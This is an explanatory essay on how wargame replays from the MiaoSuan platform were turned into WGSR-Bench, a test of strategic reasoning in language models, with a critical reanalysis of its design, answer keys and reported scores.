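# Wargame replays as a source of AI evaluation: ecological validity, strategic complexity and limits

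## What is a wargame replay, and how does it become a test question?

A wargame is a game that represents armed conflict. The players' decisions shape events, under fixed rules or an umpire's rulings. The modern form comes from early nineteenth-century Prussia. Armed forces still play wargames, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* covers their use in education and training, planning and executive decision-making. Many wargames now run on computers, which can log every match.

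*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a group in Beijing, turns such logs into a test for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. It draws 1,208 questions from matches on a single Chinese platform, MiaoSuan, and says this source ensures "ecological validity and strategic complexity". Ecological validity, in current use, is how far a test's results carry over to a stated real setting. Strategic complexity is whatever makes a decision hard in a contest: hidden information, long time horizons, many options, choices that depend on one another, and an opponent who adapts. Whether a test built this way has either property depends on what the logs contain and how the test-maker turns them into questions.

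### Two kinds of wargame

Definitions of a wargame differ on how much the human player matters. *Wargaming Design for Cyber Warfare* (Wang, 2026) presents several. Perla's, from *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), centers on human decisions, which shape events and are shaped by them, so a match between two programs is not a wargame. The US Department of Defense requires only a simulation of military operations with opposing forces and prescribed rules, data and procedures. The difference matters a little here because both people and programs play on MiaoSuan.

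The more important division between wargames is the kind of record they leave. In a discussion-based crisis game, the players mostly talk. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes one, the International Crisis War Game, in which experts on nuclear and cyber affairs play the members of a national security cabinet. Each team spends three hours working through a crisis involving an adversary and a third party, with fictional countries and a fictional map. The researchers vary parts of the story between teams, keep the adversary's behaviour constant, and measure each team's decisions about nuclear weapons. The record consists of discussion and chosen options, since the game has no battlefield to reconstruct minute by minute.

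Games of this kind also tend to rely on human adjudication, which means people decide what a player's action achieves, by fixed rules, judgement or both. *Then What?*, a CIMSEC essay on naval gaming, gives an example of judgement. The US Naval War College brought in cyber experts for a series of deterrence games to advise the umpires on what a cyberattack would do, because there were no trusted rules for this.

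The other kind descends from board games. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Palma, Santos and Dias, 2025) describes the traditional version, which has a map of hexagonal tiles, cardboard counters for the units, victory points for certain tiles, and a rulebook of dozens or even hundreds of pages. Many of the rules are numerical. *Beyond Scaling* (2026), for example, tests language models by having them play against an opponent. In its hexagonal game, entering a plain tile uses one movement point. Entering a forest takes two, and the forest blocks sight and adds 20 percent to a unit's defence. A mountain takes three and adds 50 percent.

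On a computer, software applies the rules. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a survey with the same lead author as WGSR-Bench, lists four components of a typical computer wargame: units, a map, a scenario and rules. Two sides, Red and Blue, fight, and neither sees everything, because what a unit can see depends on its sight range, the terrain and concealment rules. To resolve an attack, the software calculates its strength, adjusts it for circumstances, uses simulated dice to look up a result, and then adjusts that result. The same shot can do nothing, pin a squad down or destroy it, and destroyed units do not return to the game.

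A scenario is the map, forces, objectives and time limit from which a game starts. Wang describes a full scenario from the 2024 final of a Chinese national competition, which runs on platforms other than MiaoSuan. It covers two and a half hours of an imagined war on 4 October 2028, on the border between Russia and the rest of Europe. Each side has three players and a list of weapons with point values, and the two sides' totals differ by no more than 1.5 percent. Players score by destroying enemy weapons and preserving their own, and personnel casualties do not count. A human control team adjudicates, so the outcome depends on judgement even though the map is digital.

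### What a replay holds

A replay is a step-by-step record of the states, actions and results of one game. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of MiaoSuan replays in *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, which uses 108 matches between people from a 2021 competition. Each replay is a series of frames covering the whole match. For every hexagon, they extracted its coordinates, elevation and terrain, whether it offers concealment, and whether a road or river crosses it. For every unit, they took 53 columns of raw data, including its type, side, armour and current speed. From these frames they could also reconstruct who had spotted whom, who was firing at whom, and how much damage or suppression the fire caused. Each match also has a winner.

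So the complete record holds more than any player knew during the game. It contains Red's view, Blue's view and the true positions of units that one side never found.

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences released the replays that Chen and colleagues used, and everyone who wrote WGSR-Bench works there. The institute also runs a public website where people and programs play each other. Yin and colleagues report in the benchmark paper that the MiaoSuan archive holds over 400,000 replays. These come from tournaments and routine play involving over 1,000 AI agents and tens of thousands of participants from more than 7,000 organisations. Each side usually has three to thirty units, and a match lasts from a few hundred to 2,880 steps.

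In a typical match, both sides move towards the middle of the map with little fighting at first, then fight a sustained battle over control points. The sides are often unequal by design. According to the 2023 survey by Yin and colleagues, in some of these capture scenarios Red has a weaker force but better reconnaissance, such as a loitering munition (a small drone that circles before it strikes), while Blue has more tanks.

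The archive covers 225 scenarios, with an average of about 1,800 replays each. Its text logs take up about two terabytes, or roughly five megabytes per match, far more than anyone would give a test-taker. The archive's pictures and video would exceed a petabyte, but software generates them from the same logs, so they add no independent information about a match.

### From replay to test question

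An item is one test question and the material shown with it. The answer key is the answer that counts as correct and the rule for choosing it. Turning a five-megabyte replay into an item takes seven steps, and the test-maker has a choice at each. The following example is invented.

In the invented scenario, the side that holds a village at step 1,800 wins. Red has an infantry squad, a fighting vehicle and a drone. Blue has one tank left. At step 1,020 Red sees the tank on the road east of the village, then loses sight of it. By step 1,140 the tank is hiding in a wood to the north, with its gun trained on the village. Red's player, who does not know this, sends the squad in on foot and keeps the vehicle back on a hill. The tank fires, but the dice roll is low and the squad survives. Red goes on to win.

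1. Choose a replay. The test-maker takes this one because two experienced people played it in a tournament. A match between two programs would show different habits, and a beginner's defeat would show different mistakes.
2. Choose a moment. Much of a match is useless for the purpose: Chen and colleagues filtered out stretches of early deployment and of the endgame because the frames repeat or the result is no longer in doubt. The test-maker stops the game at step 1,140, just before the squad moves. That moment looks decisive to someone who has seen what follows; drawing a step at random would avoid the hindsight and produce many dull questions.
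3. Decide which information to show. With the tank's true position on the page there is little left to work out. The test-maker gives only Red's view, and adds the sighting from step 1,020. Leaving that sighting out would be defensible too, and would make a harder question.
4. Render the position as text or as an image. A picture of the map also tests whether a model can read the symbols. Text avoids that, but somebody has to decide which of the platform's rules to spell out, since a model cannot guess what a hill is worth. *Beyond Scaling* passes the state of its game to the models as JSON, a structured text format. The test-maker here writes plain sentences and leaves the rules out.
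5. Write the question and the options. From the same moment one could ask which Red unit is nearest the village, or where the tank is now, and the log would settle both. The test-maker instead asks what Red should do, and writes four options.
6. Set the answer key. If the rule is "what the winner did", the key is to send the squad in on foot. A panel of strong players might prefer to fly the drone first. The test-maker could also restart the game from step 1,140 and play out each option many times, which requires a program to play Blue. The test-maker follows the winner, although with other dice the same move could have lost the squad.
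7. Check the item. A colleague who has not seen the replay tries it and finds a leak: the drone option says "over the wood north of the village", which points to the tank. The test-maker rewrites it.

The finished item, still invented, looks like this:

> You command Red. It is step 1,140 of 1,800, and whoever holds the village at the end wins. Your infantry squad and your fighting vehicle are on a hill two hexagons west of the village. Your drone has not flown yet. You last saw the enemy's only remaining tank 120 steps ago, on the road east of the village. What should you do next?
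>
> A. Drive the vehicle into the village with the squad aboard.
> B. Send the squad in on foot and keep the vehicle on the hill. (key)
> C. Fly the drone around the village before moving anything else.
> D. Stay on the hill until the tank appears.

Yin and colleagues document the format of WGSR-Bench's questions fairly well, but they do not report how they picked replays or moments, what rule they used to set the correct multiple-choice answers, or whether anyone checked those answers. Questions on choosing a course of action include an image of the hexagonal map with unit positions and terrain, along with text on the forces, recent moves and environmental constraints. Most of the benchmark is multiple choice, but some items call for a free-form plan, which an AI judge (a model that scores another model's answers) rates on several scales and compares with a reference answer. Human volunteers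 also took the test, which provides scores to compare with the models' but does not verify the multiple-choice answers.

This gap is serious because steps 2 and 6 in the invented example most affect what a right answer means, and readers have to take the real benchmark's equivalent steps on trust.

### What researchers did with replays before

The conversion has precedents in machine learning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tactical Maneuver Strategy Learning from Land Wargame Replay*, trained a neural network to predict where a single piece would end its move. They framed this as choosing a good location from a set of candidates, given features such as how far the piece could move and see, and reached an accuracy of up to 78.96 percent. This is close to a multiple-choice question with recorded play as the answer key. If the labels simply follow what players did, the score measures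 agreement with those players, not whether their moves were good.

In *Introduction of a new dataset and method for location predicting*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) released a set of replays for predicting the positions of enemy units that the player could not see at the time. The complete log records those positions, so the question has a definite answer. The researchers also said that open datasets of wargame replays were extremely rare.

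Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Construction of Machine Learning Data Set for Analyzing the Replay*, built a procedure for reducing match logs to uniform training data without distorting the state of the game. Their experiment supports the procedure at moderate resolution in time and space. Chen and colleagues object that flattening a match into a structured table tends to lose useful information, especially about how units interact, so they represent each frame as a network of relations instead. The same objection applies to a test item that describes the game in a paragraph of prose, which preserves much less structure than a table with dozens of columns per unit.

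*Predicting Wargame Outcomes and Evaluating Player Performance* (2024) extracted features of players' behaviour from 335 replays and used six machine-learning models to predict the winners, reaching a peak accuracy of 96.11 percent. The models probably used data from whole matches rather than forecasting results partway through. The abstract mentions no cut-off in the match data, and it gives the main aim as finding out which kinds of behaviour contribute to victory.

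The WarGraph model of Chen and colleagues predicted winners with 90.91 percent accuracy from 1,800 frames per match. In one of their illustrations the match ends at step 1,600, and by then the input includes which units are dead. The test set was also small, about 22 matches (one fifth of 108), so 90.91 percent means 20 correct predictions. The lead of roughly nine points over the best rival models comes to two matches. Under other training settings, the same model got 18 or 19 right.

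Identifying the winner from a nearly complete record is much easier than choosing a move partway through one. A model answering the invented item has at most the first 1,140 steps to work from, and the tank has not fired by that point.

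## Why has recorded wargame play been proposed as a test of AI?

The case for replays starts from a complaint about other tests. In the WGSR-Bench paper, Yin and colleagues argue that existing tests of strategic reasoning in language models are either too easy or too uninformative. By strategic reasoning they mean judging what several parties are doing in a changing situation, making a plan, and adapting it. Their argument comes down to five premises:

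1. Strategic reasoning matters, and nobody has measured it systematically in language models.
2. The classical tasks of game theory are too simple to measure it.
3. Complex games such as StarCraft are hard enough, but tests based on them usually yield only a win or a loss.
4. Strategic reasoning combines several skills, and a useful test measures each one separately.
5. Wargames are highly complex, and records of real contests supply positions for questions about each skill.

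A classical game-theory task can be described in a few lines. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between two actions, and a small table gives the payoffs. The game has no map and requires little planning, and a model's training text probably includes analysis of it.

StarCraft is a video game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight with armies in real time. Researchers have given it a text interface so that language models can play, and a player built on one of these models beat the game's built-in AI at difficulty level 5. That result doesn't show whether the model interpreted the map well, guessed its opponent's plans, or followed a routine that happened to work.

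Professional wargamers have a similar complaint about final results. In *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) note that analysts often want to know a game's key decision points and not just who won. If a lucky missile sinks Blue's only aircraft carrier early, analysts learn little from the rest of that game, but it would be useful to know that such a loss happens in 2 to 5 percent of games.

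In the invented example of the tank in the wood, a model that sends the wrong unit into the village may have misjudged where the tank was, or guessed correctly and planned badly. Asking "where is the tank now?" and "what should Red do?" separately helps evaluators tell which mistake it made.

The complaint about wins and losses supports drawing test questions from recorded games, but it would also support drawing them from StarCraft. Records of human StarCraft play exist, and DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, began by learning from them. Choosing wargames therefore needs a separate justification, either that they are harder than StarCraft or that they are closer to the decisions people want to know about.

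### Military interest

Yin and colleagues say that strategic choices arise in settings from great-power competition to commodity pricing. Armed forces are the most obvious audience for a wargame test, and there is plenty of recent evidence that they want to use language models.

According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven system during Operation Epic Fury. At the end of August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its generative AI portal, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Researchers are also building planning tools. *IFPV* (2026), for example, describes a system in which language models draft operational plans that must respect limits on space, resources and coordination.

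The US military is also exploring the use of AI in wargaming. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US Marines and others to fight an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The players would also get a review tool that includes a language model. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) reports that the US Naval War College has held its first conference on AI in wargaming. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior Air Force official predicted on 30 November that AI would transform military wargames.

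In November 2025, CICC, a Chinese professional society for command and control, issued the standard *Requirements for the design of an intelligent wargame system*.

Cohen (2026), however, argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that could mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are.

Most of this shows interest in using AI, and the demand for tests is inferred from it. 謝 (2021), a Taiwanese defence researcher, argues more directly in *From Chess to Warfighting* that AI must pass the test of wargames before it can contribute to military decisions. But by passing he means gaining the upper hand in a computer wargame, which is the kind of end result that Yin and colleagues find uninformative.

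### Are wargames harder than other games?

AI researchers have long measured progress with games, from checkers and chess to Go, poker and StarCraft. In their 2023 survey, Yin and colleagues say the field urgently needed a new challenge once programs had beaten top StarCraft players, and they propose wargames. They support the proposal with a table of six features, in which "Atari" means simple console games of the 1970s and 1980s and "poker" means two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

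| Feature | Atari | Go | Poker | StarCraft | Wargames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect information | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long horizon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strategies that beat each other in a circle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal sides | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance with high-risk decisions | No | No | No | No | Yes |

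Information is imperfect when a player has to act without knowing the whole position. A poker player can't see an opponent's hand, and a wargame player may not know that there is an enemy tank in the wood. One measure of the problem is how many possible positions would look identical to the player. In Go the number is always one. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, put the average at about a thousand for two-player poker and 10<sup>15</sup> for Mahjong. A good move has to work across all of these positions. The "yes" for Atari is doubtful, because Goodman and colleagues class those games as having perfect information.

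A long horizon means many decisions between the start and the result. The 2023 survey gives about 150 decisions for a game of Go and thousands for StarCraft and wargames. A Red player who loses the drone in the opening may not suffer for it until an hour later, when the tank disappears. But the number of decisions varies enormously between wargames. Goodman and colleagues estimate up to 100,000 in one commercial air and naval wargame and ten or fewer in a land wargame, Flashpoint Campaigns. The number of steps is also a poor guide to the number of decisions, because players do nothing in most steps of a real-time game.

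Strategies form a circle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a hypothetical wargame, a fast armoured rush might beat patient scouting with artillery, the scouting might beat an ambush, and the ambush might beat the rush. No plan is then best against every opponent, which is awkward for a test that needs one right answer. This row does little to distinguish wargames, since Go, poker and StarCraft also get a "yes".

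Cooperation in the table mostly means coordination between units, such as a fighting vehicle covering a squad while the squad crosses open ground. One player often commands both units, so this differs from cooperation between two people who must agree on a plan. StarCraft players also have to coordinate units in this way.

Unequal sides are more distinctive of wargames. StarCraft's three races have different units and technologies, but its designers balanced them. Wargame designers often don't try to balance the sides, as in the capture scenarios with a weaker Red side. Goodman and colleagues class StarCraft II as asymmetric but add that it is fairly symmetric by the standard of wargames, a difference of degree that a yes-or-no table can't show.

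The last row covers both the dice rolled in every attack and the permanent loss of destroyed units. Unlike in StarCraft, players cannot build replacements, and according to the survey, expert players who lose a unit often lose the game.

This is also the row most open to dispute. Poker is marked "no", although the cards are random and a player can lose everything on one hand. That makes sense only if "chance" refers to how a clash is resolved, since the better poker hand always wins once the cards are shown. According to the survey itself, StarCraft has a little randomness, such as a chance to dodge, and Goodman and colleagues class it as a game of chance.

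StarCraft matches wargames on the first four rows and differs only in degree on the last two, so the claim that wargames pose problems StarCraft doesn't depends on those two rows. StarCraft may well be harder in some respects. Yin and colleagues report 300 to 3,000 possible actions at a decision point in their benchmark's scenarios, while Goodman and colleagues put StarCraft II at 100 million or more, though the two groups may not be counting the same thing.

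Another problem with using this table to defend a question-and-answer test is that the survey presents the features as obstacles to designing and training programs that play whole games. Circular strategies, for example, can trap a program that improves by playing against itself, because it may learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an older one. Dice make it hard to learn a position's value from results. A language model answering a written question isn't learning in this way, and it may fail for a simpler reason, such as misreading the map.

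### Hard and realistic are different claims

In the argument for wargame replays, support for their difficulty is used as support for their realism, and vice versa, but a task can be difficult without being realistic, or realistic without being difficult. Go is extremely hard, though nobody thinks it resembles a battle. Commanders do have to know which of their units is closest to a village, but working that out is easy.

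The objection to game-theory tasks is mainly about difficulty, as are the points about long horizons and circular strategies, which abstract games can also have. The complaint about wins and losses concerns diagnosis and would apply equally to a test unrelated to war. The claim that the questions reflect actual military decisions is about realism, and Yin and colleagues invoke ecological validity in making it. Hidden information, unequal sides and irreversible losses plausibly add both difficulty and realism. The 2023 survey describes the randomness of wargames as closer to real conditions.

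Making a wargame more realistic can mean giving the player fewer decisions. Flashpoint Campaigns has few because its designers wanted to model the limits on a real commander, who gives orders and then waits. The player enters orders at set points, then watches the next 15 to 30 minutes of simulated time. Letting the player intervene every second would make the game longer and less like real command.

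Goodman and colleagues also compare games on features that the 2023 table leaves out. In a real operation, a commander relies on brief, partial reports from units, whereas computer wargames generally show the player everything that any friendly unit can see. Orders from above may also change the objective halfway through. Partial reports and changing objectives are better evidence of realism than the number of moves, and a benchmark could score very well on the six rows above without either.

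### What an archive offers a test-maker

The large supply of recorded games is a stronger reason to use them as a test than the difficulty of wargames. MiaoSuan's archive holds more than 300 replays for every question in WGSR-Bench, so test designers can be selective about which replays they use and still write many more questions.

The situations also arise from play. Somebody designed the map and the forces, but nobody planned for the tank to end up in that wood with Red's drone still unused. A person who writes a tactical problem from scratch usually has a solution in mind and tends to shape the problem around it, whereas a position from a replay may have no good solution.

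Test-makers can compare a model's answer with the recorded decision, but the comparison is only as good as the player. A large archive can still contain little expert play. The 2023 survey lists a shortage of expert data among the difficulties facing research on strategy games, and much of MiaoSuan's archive may come from beginners or programs. Yin and colleagues had to recruit about 150 volunteers for a fresh comparison on the same questions.

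Each question should cost little to produce, though Yin and colleagues give no figure. Recorded games provide positions almost for free, but someone who understands the game still has to spend time turning each one into a sound question.

New games also keep arriving, and a model can't have memorised a match played after its training ended. This advantage depends on using recent matches and keeping them private until the test, because a model may already have trained on replays the institute has released. Yin and colleagues plan to expand the benchmark as their data accumulates.

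### Other sources of questions

Test-makers can start from history instead. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. They combined databases of wars with legal cases from the International Committee of the Red Cross and used an AI model to reconcile conflicting accounts. They then removed identifying names and had human experts review the results. They reduced long wars to single bounded engagements, such as the 1945 Handan campaign in China. The model being tested reads each scenario and recommends what to do.

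The resulting mix is not much like a competitive game. Only 19 of the 136 scenarios concern wars between states, and in 71 the ratio of forces exceeds three to one. All nine models tested did worse in these lopsided fights. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them in early 2026 but since overtaken by newer models, averaged 0.95 out of 1 for decision quality when forces were fairly even and 0.76 when they were very uneven. Li and colleagues also scored compliance with the laws of war, which WGSR-Bench doesn't systematically test. Claude complied in 92 percent of the cases where a legal constraint applied, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31 percent.

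Li and colleagues also claim ecological validity for WARBENCH, but on different grounds. Their comparison of benchmarks gives WGSR-Bench a cross for "real source", presumably because its battles took place in a simulator. That is fair if "real" means that the war happened, but real players fought the MiaoSuan contests and tried to win them, whereas no commander ever faced a WARBENCH scenario in the form the models see. To imitate the fog of war, Li and colleagues delete between 20 and 80 percent of a scenario's sentences or replace facts with conflicting reports. A replay can instead reproduce exactly what one player didn't know at a given moment.

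WARBENCH also has no recorded moves to use as correct answers. Instead, three AI judges score each recommendation against checklists written by military law experts. Legal experts are an odd choice to define good timing or a sensible allocation of forces. All three judges are also among the nine models being tested, so they help grade their own answers. Using the winner's move as the correct answer avoids this problem, though it has its own faults.

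Another option is to invent a game, as *Beyond Scaling* does. A model has less to recall when the rules are unfamiliar, but a new game has no archive of human play.

Finally, a test-maker can use live play, in which a model plays a whole game against an opponent. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In live play, the opponent can respond to what the model does, which a fixed question doesn't allow. But each result requires a whole game, and games diverge quickly, so two models soon face different positions. A question cut from a replay gives both models the same position.

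## What did the benchmark built from MiaoSuan replays measure and find?

WGSR-Bench has three separate tests, which measure how well a model understands a battlefield, understands an opponent, and decides what to do. Yin and colleagues published the results in June 2025. Skilled people beat every model by a wide margin, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores don't show what AI can do now.

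| Part | Questions | Models tested | Best model's score | People's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 424 | Four, including Qwen-VL-Max | 58.2 | 79.9 |
| Opponent modelling | 420 | DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) | 77.9 to 85.7 |
| Policy generation | 364 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Qwen 2.5 VL, Gemini 2.5 | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) | 45.0 average, 80.7 expert, 92.3 elite |

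No model took all three parts, which undermines the main purpose of dividing replays into questions, which was to find out which skill a model is weak in. DeepSeek R1 answered the questions about opponents and GPT-4.1 answered those about policy, so the results don't show whether either model is better at reading an opponent than at planning. The scores of 49.1 and 60.0 aren't comparable, because an AI judge rated the policy answers on several scales, while the opponent scores are percentages of correct answers.

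DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 read only text, which was a practical obstacle to giving them the policy questions, because those include a picture of the map. But the models that can read pictures can also read text, and nothing obvious stopped Yin and colleagues from giving them the opponent questions too.

Yin and colleagues don't report how the questions are distributed across MiaoSuan's 225 scenarios, but an even split would give each scenario five or six.

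### Reading the battlefield

The situational awareness questions range from spatial reasoning to "complex situation analysis", which means combining several kinds of information into an overall judgement. In the invented match, a spatial question might ask which Red unit is nearest the village, and the answer could be found in the log. A situation-analysis question might ask which side is better placed to hold the village at the end, and someone would have to judge the right answer unless the answer key simply used whichever side won.

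People averaged 79.9 and the best model scored 58.2. If all 424 questions count equally, the model's score has a margin of error of about five points, so the choice of questions doesn't explain people's lead of nearly 22 points.

The results for individual skills are much less reliable. Models were more than 70 percent accurate at spatial reasoning, but the four models scored only 29.2, 12.5, 37.5 and 8.3 percent on situation analysis. Yin and colleagues report a 48.4-point gap between people and models there, and conclude that models need special modules for combining information.

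Those four percentages suggest a very small set of questions. With 24 questions, they match 7, 3, 9 and 2 right answers exactly. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, a set of fewer than 400 questions can give all four figures only if its size is a multiple of 24. The figure of 24 is inferred from the percentages, and Yin and colleagues do not report it.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the top score, 9 right out of 24, it is about 0.099. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or 19 points either way. A slightly better method for small samples gives a 95 percent range of 21 to 57 percent for that model's true score, and 2 to 26 percent for the model with 2 right answers. With 48 questions, the margin on the top score would still be 14 points.

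The 48-point human lead is too large for this much noise to explain, but noise could explain most of the ranking among the models. Each question is worth more than four points, so the models with 9 and 7 right answers are more than eight points apart because of just two questions.

Two of the models also scored strangely low, getting 2 and 3 out of 24, when guessing would get about 6 if each question offered four options. Perhaps the questions had more options or required several correct choices at once, or the models failed to give their answers in the expected form. A faulty answer key is less likely, since people did well on the same questions. A modelling weakness is only one possible explanation, and special modules would fix only that one.

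Yin and colleagues also note that Qwen-VL-Max's scores ranged from 69.2 percent on one kind of task to 12.5 percent on another, and they suggest more balanced training data. The 12.5 percent probably represents only three correct answers, but the difference is still too large to be noise. However, the scores give no evidence that training data is the cause.

### Reading the opponent

The opponent-modelling part has two tasks. In the recognition task, a model sees part of a player's behaviour and must infer whether the player seeks or avoids risk and whether they prefer quick or distant gains. In the prediction task, the model is given the opponent's preferences and picks the move that such an opponent would most plausibly make next.

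If Blue's last tank is hidden in the wood with its gun trained on the village, a recognition question might ask whether Blue's player avoids risk. A cautious player might hide the tank, but so might a bold player with only one left. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that one action can have several motives. Replays record moves, sightings and damage but not temperament, so a person or a formula must have assigned a temperament to each player for the answer key, and the paper doesn't explain how.

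The puzzle is harder if the player was a program. A program that follows fixed rules may hide its tank because it has a rule to hide whenever it is outnumbered, so calling the program risk-averse would only describe that rule.

These are the scores for the three models and two of the three groups of people. People in the "general" group had no professional training in game theory or psychology.

| Task and trait | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 | General people | Professionals |
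|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise: high risk | 54.6 | 38.2 | 30.9 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Recognise: low risk | 43.1 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Recognise: long-term reward | 84.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 |
| Recognise: short-term reward | 45.2 | 58.1 | 41.9 | 72.0 | 87.8 |
| Predict: high risk | 31.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Predict: low risk | 21.9 | 33.2 | 28.3 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Predict: long-term reward | 60.6 | 61.5 | 60.6 | 84.1 | 89.8 |
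| Predict: short-term reward | 48.3 | 42.7 | 48.3 | 82.7 | 93.7 |
| Overall | 49.1 | 47.9 | 45.9 | 77.9 | 85.7 |

Humans lead by a wide margin in nearly every row, and in the prediction task no model comes within 20 points of either group. But several of the paper's finer conclusions don't fit these numbers.

Yin and colleagues write that models struggle particularly with bold opponents, and suggest that this is because most training text describes cautious behaviour. They say the models scored below 40 on high risk in both tasks, but DeepSeek R1 scored 54.6 on recognising high risk. In the prediction task, all three models did worse with cautious opponents than with bold ones, though they should have done better if training text had taught them how cautious people behave.

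The models differed more in recognition than in prediction. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 were more than 12 points apart on three of the four traits in recognition, while their largest gap in prediction was 11.3 points. The paper states the opposite, that the models differed more in prediction, and says these two were more than 12 points apart there in places.

Another claim is that the models are strong at recognising players who pursue long-term rewards. DeepSeek R1 scored 84.0 on this, above the professionals' 83.3 and the general group's 72.8, and this is the only row where a model beat people. But the same model scored 45.2 on recognising short-term players. A model that always answered "long-term" would score 100 on the first row and 0 on the second, so a high score on the long-term row alone doesn't show that a model can tell the two kinds of player apart.

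As with the situation-analysis scores, the number of questions can be inferred from the scores. The long-term scores fit a set of 25 questions, of which DeepSeek R1 got 21 right, and the short-term scores fit a set of 31, of which it got 14 right. If each question offered only those two answers, DeepSeek R1 answered "long-term" to 38 of the 56 questions, although that was the right answer to only 25. It got 35 right in total, while random guessing would get about 28. Its high long-term score may therefore mostly reflect a tendency to answer "long-term" rather than skill at identifying those cases.

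On the same assumption, the models were no better than guessing at recognising attitudes to risk. Guessing would average 50 across the high-risk and low-risk rows, while DeepSeek R1 averages 48.9, Qwen3 42.7 and DeepSeek V3 40.9. Yin and colleagues say in one place that the overall scores are above the random baseline and in another that the models often inferred traits at near-random levels. Without the number of options, readers can't tell how any of these scores compares with guessing. The paper mentions wording such as "moderately high risk", which suggests that some questions had more than two answers.

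Anyone with access to the data could check two smaller oddities. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 have the same scores, 60.6 and 48.3, on the two reward rows of the prediction task. This could be a coincidence, since the models are closely related, or a copying error. The paper's text gives DeepSeek R1 a "risk recognition score" of 55.8, which is higher than either of its risk scores in the table. That figure is close to the model's average over all four recognition rows, so the label is probably wrong.

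The three models' overall scores are too close to rank the models reliably. The scores lie within 3.2 points of one another, and on 420 questions each has a margin of error of nearly five points.

### Deciding what to do

The policy questions cover 28 types of decision, with an average of 13 questions per type. Some are multiple choice and others ask for a written plan. A written-plan version of the question about the squad and the village would ask Red's player for orders instead of offering four options.

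Yin and colleagues sort the questions into four kinds of game. In a non-cooperative game, each player pursues its own ends. In a game of incomplete information, players lack some relevant facts. In a sequential game, players act one after another and can respond to earlier moves. In a cooperative game, several players coordinate. These kinds overlap heavily. The village question could go under any of the first three because Red and Blue want opposite things, a tank is hidden, and the position follows a long chain of earlier moves. A match with two sides has no coalitions in the ordinary sense, so the "coalition coordination" questions are presumably about units on the same side working together.

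An AI judge, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, scores the answers from both models and people. It gives one to five points for each of five qualities:

- getting the facts of the position right
- reasoning consistently
- following accepted strategic principles
- predicting consequences
- writing a clear and complete answer

The scoring system can add a point for innovation. It also compares each answer with a reference answer, while allowing for different plans that may be equally good, and checks whether the answer complies with ethical guidelines and the platform's limits. A weighted formula combines all these results into a score out of 100. The weights depend on the type and complexity of the task, but Yin and colleagues don't list them.

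The procedure does not play the plans out. If a clear, well-organised order would get the squad killed, the judge can detect the flaw only from the text. The test therefore measures how one AI model rated the plans in 2025. How reliable such judges are is a separate question.

The scoring may also have been biased, because the judge was a version of Qwen 2.5 VL, one of the four models tested. The results don't give the tested model's size, so it may be the judge itself or a smaller version. It came third, so any bias in its favour wasn't enough to put it first, but could still have raised its score by a few points. Yin and colleagues report no second judge for comparison.

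| | Non-cooperative | Incomplete information | Sequential | Coalition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite people | 91.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 92.3 |
| Expert people | 79.2 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 58.5 | 50.6 | 56.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 58.8 | 55.6 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| Average people | 42.8 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
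| Gemini 2.5 | 24.6 | 32.0 | 35.7 | 33.1 | 30.0 |

Yin and colleagues' main finding from this table is that models are especially weak at coalition coordination, where GPT-4.1 scores 33 points below elite humans. They call this the most pronounced deficit, attribute it to how current models handle several interacting agents, and name multi-agent reasoning modules as the field's most critical need.

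GPT-4.1 trails elite humans by a similar margin in every category. The gap is 33.3 points in non-cooperative games, 30.7 in games with incomplete information, 32.7 in sequential games and 33.0 in coalition games. Coalition games are GPT-4.1's second-best category and the one where it comes closest to expert humans, trailing them by 17.2 points, compared with 21.0 in non-cooperative games.

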